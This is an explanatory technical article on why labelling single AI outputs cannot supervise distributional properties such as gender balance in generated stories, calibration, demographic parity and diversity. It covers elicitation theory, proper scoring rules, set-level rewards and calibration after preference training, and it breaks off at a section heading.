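# Supervising distributional properties that no single training label can express

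## What is a distributional property, and why does labelling single outputs miss it?

A distributional property of an AI system is a property of many of its outputs taken together that no single output has. One example is the share of a model's stories that have a woman as the hero. Another is how closely the confidence a model states matches how often it is right. Developers care about these properties, but they train their systems mostly by judging one output at a time.

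Suppose a publisher asks a language model for a hundred short children's stories about a lawyer. An editor checks that each one is well written, suitable for children and about a lawyer, and passes all hundred. In every story the lawyer is a man. The editor was right to pass each story, since there is nothing wrong with a story about a male lawyer, but the collection as a whole is flawed because none of its lawyers are women. This example is only slightly exaggerated. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) found that just 18% of the stories they drew from one of Google's open models had a female lawyer.

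A pointwise property is one that each output has or lacks by itself, such as being about sport. The distinction between pointwise and distributional properties comes from *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020), which puts both kinds in the same form. Each text scores 1 if it has a given feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the property is the average score that the model's outputs should have. The paper's example sets an average of 1 for "is about sport" and 0.5 for "mentions a female character". An average of 1 is possible only if every text scores 1, so checking each text also checks the average. The same is true of an average of 0, as with "contains a slur". But an average of 0.5 doesn't require any particular text to mention a female character or to leave one out.

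### Calibration, parity and diversity

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the answers to which a calibrated model attaches 70% confidence, 70% are right. One answer cannot show whether this holds. If a model gives an answer with 70% confidence and the answer is wrong, that is what ought to happen three times in ten. Measuring calibration takes a confidence score and a verdict on correctness for each answer, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), so the raw material is a pile of single cases. The property appears only when somebody groups the answers by confidence and counts. It is also a weaker property than it sounds. A model that gets 60 questions in 100 right and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence gives a reader no help in telling the right answers from the wrong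 ones, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. (Smith and colleagues also speak of "calibrating" a model when they mean matching a target share of outputs, which is a different property.)

Demographic parity concerns the rates at which a system gives a certain decision or output to different groups. A lender's model satisfies parity if it approves applicants from two groups at the same rate or, in the looser version that *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) uses, at rates that differ by no more than a preset tolerance. If 600 applicants come from one group and 400 from the other, and the model approves a fifth of each, it approves 120 and 80, so the groups make up 60% and 40% of both applications and approvals. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that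 equal rates and proportional representation are equivalent, and classes parity as a measure of fairness to groups, not to individuals. An auditor cannot tell from one rejected application whether the model satisfies parity. Parity also doesn't guarantee that the right people within each group got the loans.

Diversity means that a model's answers to an open request differ from one another. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected many responses to a single request for the biography of an invented historical figure, and most of the figures were named Elara. Each biography would have been acceptable on its own. Language models are also weak at generating random numbers, where the right behaviour is just a spread of answers. Diversity is harder to define than a rate, because text has no agreed unit of variation. Reif and colleagues interviewed thirteen researchers,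 one of whom had seen a model produce stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether those counted as similar. More variety is not always better, since a question of fact calls for the same answer each time.

### How training on single outputs works

A per-case label is a judgement, score or reward that a person or an automated system gives to one output without regard to the others. Most of the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant relies on these labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes their main forms.

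In supervised training, developers collect prompts with good responses written by people or other models, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. With ratings, a labeller reads one response and scores it, say from 1 to 5. With pairwise preferences, which are more common, the labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then fit a second network, called a reward model, to many such choices. It takes a prompt and a single response and outputs a number, which is higher for the sort of response that labellers preferred. Some tasks allow an automatic check instead of human judgement, such as running the code that a model has written (*Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, 2025).

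Pairwise preferences still produce a score for each response on its own, even though the labeller compares two outputs to decide which is better. Supervised examples are more of an exception, because a model that imitates a dataset well learns its proportions as well as its style. If half the lawyers in a collection of stories are women, the model can learn that share. But someone has to arrange the collection that way, because a writer who contributes one good story can't see the overall mix.

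The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Using the model means drawing a response from that distribution. A reward is a numerical score for how good a response is. Lambert notes that developers of language models usually give one reward to the whole response rather than one to each word. Training shifts the policy towards responses with higher rewards. The base model is the model before the training step under discussion.

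Chasing reward alone tends to spoil a model, because the reward is only a stand-in for what developers want, and a model can score well with repetitive or nonsensical text. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, and they measure the movement by KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a trained policy $\pi$ and a base model $\pi_0$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

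where the sum runs over all possible responses $y$ to a prompt. In words: draw responses from the trained model, ask of each one how many times likelier it has become than it was under the base model, and average the logarithms. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. It grows large when the trained model often produces things that the base model hardly ever produced. It is not a distance in the strict sense, since swapping the two models generally changes the number. Training maximises the average reward minus a constant, $\beta$, times this divergence, and a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to where it started.

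### Same labels, different models

Suppose the editor scores the lawyer stories from 1 to 5, and every story about a man has a twin about a woman that differs only in the name and pronouns and gets the same score. One model writes a hundred stories about men. Another writes the same hundred but replaces every second story with its twin. Both models get the same score on each story, so the editor could not tell them apart by their scores, even after scoring many more stories.

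An obvious repair is to have the editor add something to the score of stories about women. It overshoots. If a share $p$ of the stories are about women, and such stories earn $r_w$ on average while stories about men earn $r_m$, then the average reward is

$$p\,r_w + (1-p)\,r_m .$$

This is a straight line in $p$. If $r_w$ is larger, the score is highest at $p = 1$, where the model writes only about women. If $r_m$ is larger, the best-scoring model never writes about women. If they are equal, every mix scores the same. No choice of $r_w$ and $r_m$ makes an even split score higher than every other mix.

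The KL penalty does depend on the mix, but it is lowest at the base model's mix. Suppose 20% of the lawyers in the base model's stories are women, and training changes only that share. Moving the share to zero or to half gives exactly the same divergence from the base model, about 0.22. If twin stories receive equal scores, the all-male model and the balanced one therefore have the same reward and the same penalty, and keeping the base model's 20% beats both.

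Khalifa and colleagues state without qualification that techniques maximising rewards on individual outputs cannot enforce distributional conditions. This follows from simple arithmetic when the labels are the same whatever the lawyer's gender, but it would be too strong a claim about every possible score for a single output, as calibration shows. Suppose two models give identical answers to a hundred questions and get 60 right, but one attaches 60% confidence to each answer and the other attaches 95%. A labeller who only marks answers right or wrong gives each model 60 marks and misses the difference in confidence. A labeller whose score for each answer also depended on the stated confidence could detect it.

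### A share of what?

A rate or a spread is always measured over a reference population, which is a set of prompts, people or samples, and the choice of population can reverse the verdict. For example, suppose one model always makes lawyers men and nurses women, while another makes each of them a woman half the time. Over an equal mix of lawyer and nurse prompts, both models produce women half the time, but only the second does so within each occupation.

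| | Women among lawyers | Women among nurses | Women overall, 50 lawyer and 50 nurse prompts | Women overall, 80 lawyer and 20 nurse prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped model | 0% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Mixed model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Over an even mix of prompts, the stereotyped model is perfectly balanced, but it gives the same gender every time within each prompt, so anyone who asks for a lawyer gets a man. The balance also disappears once users ask for lawyers more often than for nurses. Researchers who study stories take this problem seriously. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) collected 75 stories for each of 106 occupations from each of ten models, which allows counts per occupation as well as overall. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites earlier work on ChatGPT's stories that found too many women in stereotypically female fields. Smith and colleagues avoid the problem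 by setting a separate target for each profession's prompt.

With decisions about people, the two ways of measuring can conflict. For example, a college might have an easy department that admits 60% of applicants from each of two groups and a hard one that admits 20% from each. If 80 of 100 applicants from one group apply to the easy department and the rest apply to the hard one, 52 get in. If only 20 of 100 from the other group apply to the easy department, 28 get in. The college as a whole lacks parity even though each department has it. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) states the general rule that when the groups differ in the contexts they come from, parity within each context and parity averaged over contexts do not imply each other.

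The narrower population is not always the right one. A parent who asks for a story about "my daughter, who is a lawyer" wants a woman every time, so requiring balance within that prompt would make no sense. Choosing the population also doesn't determine the target. Smith and colleagues aim for equal numbers of men and women, but they also report that women made up 41% of American attorneys in 2024, and someone who wanted stories to mirror the profession would aim for that share.

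### What reviewers can approve without noticing

The leading companies still use human judgements of single outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the company engages workers through data platforms to help improve its models by selecting preferred responses and evaluating safety. A worker doing this sees the responses on their own screen but not the thousands that colleagues are approving, and so cannot see what those responses have in common.

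Looking at a few more outputs can reveal an extreme imbalance but not a small one. Reif and colleagues interviewed researchers who often drew five to ten responses to get a feel for a prompt. Ten lawyer stories are enough to raise suspicion of a model that only writes about men, since a balanced model would produce ten men in a row about once in a thousand tries. But ten stories are far too few to tell a share of 40% from a share of 50%. Chance alone typically moves the share by some 16 percentage points in a sample of ten, and still by 5 points in a sample of a hundred.

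OpenAI's public models drifted in this way, using more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) notes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. But ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit became more noticeable in later models.

OpenAI traced the creatures to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, this reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them. Unlike the editor's even-handed scores for the lawyer stories, these labels favored one kind of response, and training amplified that preference. But a reviewer reading the responses one at a time would still have had little reason to object to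 any of them. The reference population also mattered, because the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so an average over all users hid how concentrated the habit was. OpenAI's staff and users noticed the creatures after seeing them repeatedly, and the company established the pattern by counting words across its models' responses.

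## Which properties can a score on one output capture in principle?

Khalifa and colleagues' claim that rewards on single outputs cannot enforce distributional conditions is right for some properties and wrong for others. Researchers in two fields have worked out which ones. Reinforcement learning researchers ask which behaviours a reward can make uniquely best, and statisticians ask which facts about a population they can learn by minimising an average of scores on single observations. Both answers rest on the fact that averages over single cases are linear, meaning that the average for a mixture of two populations is the same mixture of their averages.

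### Why a fixed reward cannot single out a mixture

Take one prompt, and let $p(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives output $y$. If $g(y)$ is the reward for that output, the expected reward is

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,g(y).$$

Each probability appears once, multiplied by a constant, so the expression is linear in the policy. The straight line in the lawyer stories example was the case with two kinds of output. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so with any number of outputs, a policy that always gives a top-scoring output does at least as well as any other.

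If a reward scores each output separately, an even mix of outputs A and B can be optimal only if both get the same score. Always giving A is then optimal too, so the reward won't correct a model that drifts towards A.

According to GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, it is well known in classical reinforcement learning theory that there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it gives the same output every time. They add that most standard training methods are designed to converge to such a policy.

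Collecting more scores for each output doesn't help, because any combination of them is still a score for one output. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a set of reward functions that each give 1 to a different acceptable output and 0 to everything else, and they allow any formula, including nonlinear ones, for combining an output's scores into one number. To favour an even spread over the acceptable outputs, the formula has to treat them all alike. The expected combined score then depends only on how often the policy produces an acceptable output, not on how evenly it spreads its outputs among the acceptable ones.

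The same goes for disagreement between labellers once their scores are averaged. GX-Chen and colleagues tested an extreme case with a small network that outputs integers. One reward function gave +1 if all the integers had the same parity as the last integer of the prompt, and −1 if all of them had the opposite parity. A second function gave the reverse. The average reward was therefore zero for every possible output, and ordinary reward training did not change the network's performance.

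The argument assumes that the reward stays fixed while the policy changes and that the objective consists only of that reward. Adding a KL penalty curves the objective and usually makes some mixture best, though which mixture depends on the base model. The argument also applies to only one prompt at a time. Over many prompts, a fixed reward can produce an even split if the developer marks in advance half the prompts as calling for a woman and half as calling for a man. But the best policy then resembles the stereotyped model of lawyers and nurses, and someone has to choose the share before any labelling begins.

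### Which statistics a loss can recover

Statisticians usually start with a fixed population and want a number that describes it, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward is fixed and the population of outputs changes. A forecaster reports a number $r$, and a loss function $L(r,y)$ gives a penalty once $y$ is observed. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, call a statistic elicitable if there is a loss function whose average, for every population, is smallest exactly when $r$ is the true value of the statistic. Developers mostly fit machine learning models by minimising an average loss over a dataset, and elicitable statistics are the ones they can learn directly this way.

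The mean is elicitable through squared loss. If a population has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average penalty for reporting $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-Y)^2\big] = (r-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2 .$$

The forecaster cannot change $\sigma^2$, and the other term is smallest when $r = \mu$. The median instead minimizes the expected absolute loss $|r-y|$.

The share of outputs with some property is the mean of a 0-or-1 label on each output, so labels on single outputs are enough to measure it. But a fixed reward on single outputs cannot keep a model at a share of one half. Much of the confusion about what these labels can do comes from treating measuring a share and training a model to match it as the same task.

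A statistic is elicitable only if its level sets are convex. A level set is the collection of all populations for which the statistic has a given value, such as all populations with a mean of 3. It is convex if every mixture of two populations in it also has that value. The condition goes back to Osband in 1985, and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (not the Lambert of the textbook) made it part of the modern theory in 2008.

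To prove this, suppose that a loss elicits the statistic, and that the statistic has the value $r$ on both populations P and Q. On a mixture with a fraction $\lambda$ from P and the rest from Q, the average loss of any report is $\lambda$ times its average loss on P plus $1-\lambda$ times its average loss on Q. The report $r$ minimizes the loss on both populations, so it also minimizes the loss on the mixture, and the mixture must have the value $r$.

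Variance fails the test. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a coin that always lands heads has a variance of 0, and so does a coin that always lands tails. Someone who picks one of these coins at random and tosses it once gets heads half the time, so the even mixture of the two is the same as a fair coin. If a loss elicited variance, 0 would be the best report for both trick coins and, by the argument above, for the fair coin as well. But the fair coin has a variance of 1/4, so no loss elicits variance.

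A statistic can have convex level sets and still not be elicitable. Frongillo and Kash give the example of the mode, the most common value, for measurements on a continuous scale. But for statistics that change only slightly when the population changes slightly, convex level sets are both necessary and sufficient under mild technical conditions. Steinwart and colleagues proved this in 2014, and *The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) draws on their theorem.

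The trick coins also cause a problem for calibration. Suppose half of a shop's customers buy something on every visit and the other half never do. A perfect forecaster of variance would report 0 for each customer. But among customers with a forecast of 0, purchases have a variance of 1/4, so the perfect forecaster looks miscalibrated. Noarov and Roth show that every continuous statistic that is not elicitable has this problem on some simple population. Elicitable statistics avoid it, and a forecaster can even be calibrated for them within each of several overlapping groups, which is called multicalibration. Variance can be calibrated if the forecaster also reports the mean, since the two kinds of customer then get different forecasts.

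The usual way around the obstacle is to report an extra number. Variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and both of those means are elicitable, so a forecaster can report the two and compute the variance from them. Frongillo and Kash study how many numbers each statistic requires. Variance requires two, while the square of the mean fails the convexity test but requires only one, because the forecaster can report the mean and square it. Some statistics require as many numbers as the whole distribution. Entropy, a common measure of how spread out a distribution is, requires one number fewer than there are possible outcomes, which is enough to specify every probability because the last follows from the rest.

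### What a second observation adds

A single toss cannot separate a fair coin from a trick coin picked at random, but two tosses of the same coin can. The trick coin always gives the same result twice, while the fair coin does so only half the time. Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, which studies losses that compare one report with several observations drawn independently from the same population. Their loss for variance is

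$$\ell(r, y_1, y_2) = \Big(r - \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1-y_2)^2\Big)^2 .$$

Half the squared difference between two draws equals the variance on average, and squared loss recovers averages. For the fair coin, the two tosses differ half the time. The value is 1/2 when they differ and 0 when they match, so its average is 1/4. For either trick coin, the value is always 0.

The convexity test doesn't rule this out because the average over pairs is not linear in the population. The probability of seeing $y_1$ and then $y_2$ is $p(y_1)p(y_2)$, so the average loss contains squares and products of probabilities. With $m$ observations, it contains products of up to $m$ probabilities.

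The saving can be much larger than it is for variance. Consider the chance that two independent draws coincide, known as the collision probability:

$$C(p) = \Pr[y_1 = y_2] = \sum_y p(y)^2 .$$

If the score uses one observation at a time, a forecaster has to report as many numbers to determine $C$, the probability that two draws match, as to determine entropy. For a model that chooses its heroes' names from a list of a thousand, that is 999 numbers. With two observations, one number is enough. The loss is the squared difference between the reported number and a value that is 1 if the two draws match and 0 if they don't.

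The collision probability $C$ is higher when a model's outputs are less diverse. If a model gives $k$ different outputs equally often, $C$ is $1/k$, so $1/C$ can serve as an effective number of outputs. If two stories count as the same whenever their lawyers have the same gender, a model that writes only about men has a collision probability of 1. A model that writes about women 20% of the time has 0.68, and a balanced model has 0.5, the lowest value possible with two kinds of story.

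Casalaina-Martin and colleagues give an example from ecology, using $1/\sqrt{C}$ as an index of biodiversity. Suppose a researcher wants to know how species diversity in a region depends on rainfall. The researcher can fit diversity to rainfall directly using pairs of observations from the same region, whereas a loss on single observations requires modeling how common every species is in every climate, including many rare species.

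The collision probability has two weaknesses as a measure of variety in text. First, it depends mostly on the common outputs. If a model gives one output half the time, $C$ is about 0.255 when the other half is spread evenly over 50 outputs and about 0.250 when it is spread over 5,000, though most readers would call the second model far more varied. Second, somebody has to decide what counts as a match. Two long biographies almost never match word for word, so a model whose heroes were all called Elara could still have a collision probability near zero.

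Developers can replace exact matches with a graded measure of similarity. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), which trains models on mathematics problems, converts the reasoning in each solution into a list of numbers and compares the lists. To check this measure, the researchers took pairs of solutions that it rated as very similar or very different and asked a separate language model whether both used the same approach. Over 60 competition problems, its answers matched the measure's ratings for 77% of the similar pairs and 91% of the different ones, so the measure is usable but noisy. An average of pairwise similarities contains products of two probabilities, as $C$ does, so no fixed score on single outputs can capture it either.

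Pairs of observations have to be independent draws from the same distribution, which Frongillo and Kash call a much stronger assumption about the available information. A language model meets it easily, since anyone can run the same prompt twice. The assumption is harder to meet with records about people, because a dataset rarely contains two people with identical features, so Casalaina-Martin and colleagues suggest pairing people with similar features. They tested this on simulated data in which the average outcome followed a wave and the variance was constant. Given enough data, fitting a straight line to the variance of neighbouring pairs worked much better than fitting straight lines to the mean and the mean square, then combining them. They had designed the simulation to suit the method, since a straight line fits a constant variance well and a wave badly.

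Some properties need more than two observations if the report must be a single number. The chance that three draws all coincide takes three observations, the chance that four coincide takes four, and so on. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues also construct a smooth but contrived statistic for which no finite number of observations is enough when the report is a single number.

### When is a reward for a set more than a reward for each output?

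The same distinction appears in reinforcement learning when developers give one reward to several outputs together. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a score $f(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ for $n$ outputs that the policy draws independently. They count it as a new kind of objective only if no function $g$ of a single output, independent of the policy, satisfies

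$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(y_1,\dots,y_n)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[g(y)\big] \quad \text{for every policy.}$$

If such a $g$ exists, developers could reward each output by $g$ and get the same optimum, so the set adds nothing in principle.

The average reward of a set captures nothing that a score on one output cannot. Its expected value is the expected reward of one output, so the ordinary reward serves as the single-output score $g$. An editor who reports the average mark of ten stories gives a less noisy number than an editor who marks one story, but creates no incentive for the ten stories to differ.

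A penalty for missing a target share passes. Take sets of two lawyer stories and a target of one half, and let the score be minus the squared difference between the set's share of women and 1/2. A set with one woman and one man scores 0, and any other set scores −1/4. If the model writes about women with probability $p$, the expected score is

$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big].$$

This is −1/4 for a model that writes only about men or only about women, and −1/8 for a model that writes about each half the time. Suppose the average of a single-output reward $g$ equaled this score for every policy. Then $g$ would have to be −1/4 for a story about a woman, to match the all-women model, and −1/4 for a story about a man, to match the all-men model. The balanced model would then also average −1/4, but its score is −1/8, so no such $g$ exists. The even split is now the only best policy.

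Every set objective would fail the test if $g$ were allowed to depend on the policy. As Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) explain in *Poly-EPO*, a follow-up on language models, averaging a set score over the other outputs that the current policy might produce turns it into a score for one output. In the example, a story about a woman would get $-p/4$ and a story about a man would get $-(1-p)/4$. If 20% of the model's lawyers are women, those scores are −0.05 and −0.20, so stories about women score higher. If 80% are women, stories about men score higher, and at 50% the two scores are equal. A reward on single outputs can therefore steer a model to a balanced share, provided that somebody keeps recalculating the reward as the share changes.

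Small sets introduce a bias for targets other than one half. For sets of $n$ stories and a target share $t$, the expected score is

$$-(p-t)^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The last term comes from chance variation between sets. It penalises mixing, so it pushes the best policy towards whichever extreme is nearer. With sets of four and a target of 20%, the best policy writes about women only 10% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues warn more generally that when an objective applies a nonlinear function to average rewards, the simple way of estimating it from samples gives biased training updates. Here, the problem can be solved by scoring two stories together with $-(a_1-t)(a_2-t)$, where $a_i$ is 1 if story $i$ is about a woman and 0 otherwise. Because the draws are independent, the average score is exactly $-(p-t)^2$, which is highest at the target.

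A set score can be impossible to reproduce with single labels and still not encourage variety. One popular set score takes the highest reward among $n$ attempts, so a model gets full marks if any attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected score is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is not linear in $p$ for two or more attempts, so no fixed $g$ reproduces it. But GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same correct answer every time still gets full marks. Their alternative uses several reward functions, one for each acceptable answer, and credits the set with its best output under each. If the reward functions have equal weight, the only optimum is an even spread over the acceptable answers.

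### What each property needs

One label per output is enough to supervise average quality, because average quality is linear in the policy. One label is also enough for stated probabilities if the score takes them into account, as a proper scoring rule does. The linearity argument doesn't rule this out, because the developer wants one particular probability for each question, not a mixture of several.

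For a target share, each output needs only a yes-or-no label, but the reward for a "yes" has to depend on how common "yes" currently is. A developer can set that reward with a multiplier that rises while the share is too low and falls when it is too high. Demographic parity works in much the same way, because the approval rate within each group is also a share. If the records show who belongs to which group, a multiplier can adjust the reward based on the gap between two groups' rates.

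A developer could in principle specify diversity as a long list of target shares. If the developer knew every name a model might give its heroes and wanted each equally often, a separate multiplier for each name would be enough. A thousand names would require 999 multipliers, the same number that a forecaster had to report to find the collision probability from single observations. Usually nobody can write the list in advance, so the practical choice is to compare several outputs with one another.

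| Property | How it depends on single outputs | What training needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | An average of scores | One label per output |
| Accuracy of stated probabilities | An average of scores, with one best report for each question | One label per output, in a score that also uses the stated probability |
| Target share | An average of yes-or-no labels that must equal a set value | One label per output, and a multiplier set from the current share in the population |
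| Demographic parity | A difference between two groups' averages that must be near zero | One decision and one group label per case, and a multiplier set from the gap in the population |
| Diversity | The chance that outputs match, or their average similarity | Several outputs for the same prompt, scored together |

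## Why can calibration be trained one answer at a time?

Developers can score each answer and its stated confidence so that a model does best, on average, by stating the true probability that the answer is correct. A model that does this on every question is calibrated across all of them, so developers can train calibration without comparing answers.

### The Brier score

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if the forecaster always gets the best expected score by stating the true chance. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasting in 1950. Suppose a model states a probability $q$ that its answer is right, and let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is then the penalty $(q-a)^2$.

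Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The model pays $(1-q)^2$ seven times in ten and $q^2$ three times in ten, so the expected penalty is

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = (q-0.7)^2 + 0.21 .$$

If the model is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, stating 0.5 gives 0.25 and stating 1.0 gives 0.30. No stated confidence can bring the average loss below 0.21, which is the variance of the outcome. This is squared loss again, and the mean that minimizes it is the chance of being right.

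Some reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between $q$ and $a$, its expected value for the same answer would be $0.7 - 0.4q$. That is 0.42 for stating 0.7 but 0.30 for stating 1.0, so the model would do best by claiming certainty about anything more likely than not. The logarithmic score is proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. This penalty has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can produce an arbitrarily large penalty.

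The Brier score also falls whenever a model corrects a miscalibrated group of answers. The model that states 95% confidence in each of a hundred answers and gets 60 right has an average penalty of 0.3625. If it stated 60% instead, the penalty would be 0.24. The difference, 0.1225, is the square of the 0.35 gap between its confidence and its accuracy. A loss is strictly proper if, like the Brier score, it makes the true probability the only best report. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that, for such losses, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for replacing its stated values with other values would lower its average loss.

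### Calibrated but uninformative

A model that states the base rate on every answer, such as an uninformative 60%, also passes this test. Suppose 50 of the hundred questions are easy, with a 90% chance of being right on each, and 50 are hard, with a 30% chance. A model that states 90% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones is also perfectly calibrated, and much more useful.

The constant forecast has an average Brier penalty of 0.24, and the informative one has 0.15. A proper score therefore encourages a model to tell easy questions from hard ones as well as to get the overall level right. A training objective that measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy would rate both forecasts as perfect.

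Researchers often separately report how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 when every answer has the same confidence and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

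### Measuring the error

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. Within each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big| .$$

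An error of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points in the average bin. The model with 95% stated confidence and 60% accuracy has an error of 0.35.

The choice of bins can distort the measured error. Suppose a model states 49% on half its answers, all of which are right, and 51% on the other half, all of which are wrong. With a bin edge at 50%, the error is 0.51. If the model raises every stated confidence by two points, all the answers land in one bin, with an average confidence of 52% and an accuracy of 50%. The error drops to 0.02, although the model has barely changed. Wide bins can also hide overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out, while bins with few answers are noisy. With a hundred answers in a bin at 70%, chance alone typically moves the observed accuracy by four or five points, and these errors don't cancel across bins because the measure uses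 absolute values.

Błasiok and colleagues use smooth calibration error, which avoids the jumps. It multiplies each difference between outcome and forecast by a weight that can change only gradually with the forecast, then takes the largest average that any such weighting can produce. In the example above, it stays below 0.03 both before and after the two-point shift. Most papers on language models still report the binned version, so small differences between their results are weak evidence that one model is better calibrated than another.

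### When a proper score is not enough

A proper score produces calibration only if the label is the outcome itself. Suppose reviewers like confident prose, and their marks add 0.2 times the stated confidence to the reward. The model then maximizes its reward by stating 80% confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being correct. Grading errors have a similar effect. If an automatic checker passes one wrong answer in ten, answers with a 70% chance of being correct pass 73% of the time, and the model learns to state 73%, which is the chance of passing the checker rather than the chance of being correct.

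The model must also be able to reach the optimum, or at least make simple corrections to its own confidence. Błasiok and colleagues show how this can fail with logistic regression, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve by minimising the logarithmic score. Their example has two equally common classes. A measurement is spread evenly between −3 and 1 in one class and between −1 and 3 in the other. In the overlap, from −1 to 1, the two classes are equally likely, so the right forecast is 50%. But the best-fitting S-curve climbs from about 19% to about 81% across the overlap, so when the model assigns a class a 70% probability, that class is correct only half the time.

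A constant forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated in this example, and logistic regression could produce it. Logistic regression fits the miscalibrated curve instead because that curve separates the classes better and so has a lower loss. A flexible enough model could be calibrated and also separate the classes well, by flattening the curve in the overlap and steepening it at the edges.

This suggests a condition much weaker than finding the best possible model. For squared loss, Błasiok and colleagues define the post-processing gap as the largest amount by which a gradual adjustment of the stated probabilities could lower the average loss. They prove that

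$$(\text{smooth calibration error})^2 \;\le\; \text{post-processing gap} \;\le\; 2 \times (\text{smooth calibration error}) .$$

If no gradual adjustment can reduce the loss by more than 0.01, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1, though the model may still be far from the best possible forecaster. A deep neural network can represent such adjustments with a few extra layers, so a well-trained one should gain little from them. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation of why many modern networks are calibrated, but they do not claim to prove that training always produces calibration.

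The adjustment must also fail to reduce the loss on new data. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly but were badly calibrated on other images. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that the classifiers' training loss had become a poor indicator of their loss on new images, and that this is less of a problem for models trained on huge datasets.

### Language models before and after preference training

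Language models are first trained on text with a proper score. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and developers minimise the logarithmic penalty on the word that follows. This makes base models fairly well calibrated about the next word, and so also about the answer to a multiple-choice question when the next word is the letter of an answer.

It is less obvious that this holds for answers a model can phrase in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this by drawing 50 responses to each question and grouping those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, using models from four families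 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

Models trained further to become assistants were often miscalibrated, typically through overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained further only by imitating good responses were better calibrated than a version with additional training on pairwise preferences, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, since imitation uses the logarithmic score, a proper score, and the preference method does not use a proper score. The comparison covers only one model lineage, but the wider set of evaluations is consistent with it.

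The pattern goes back at least to 2023. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed a higher calibration error after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Reasoning before answering can also make a model poorly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they worked through mathematics problems step by step. On the easier problems, the models' most common answer was nearly always right, but it often led the alternatives by only a small margin. To correct this while learning to predict text, a model would have to anticipate its own spread of final answers before starting to reason. The researchers tested that explanation by training a small add-on to predict the spread from the question alone. Models whose spread the add-on predicted well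 were also better calibrated.

This kind of confidence comes from repeated sampling. The methods below instead train a model to write a probability next to its answer, which takes less compute, but learning to predict text doesn't automatically teach a model to do this.

### Why right-or-wrong marks encourage guessing

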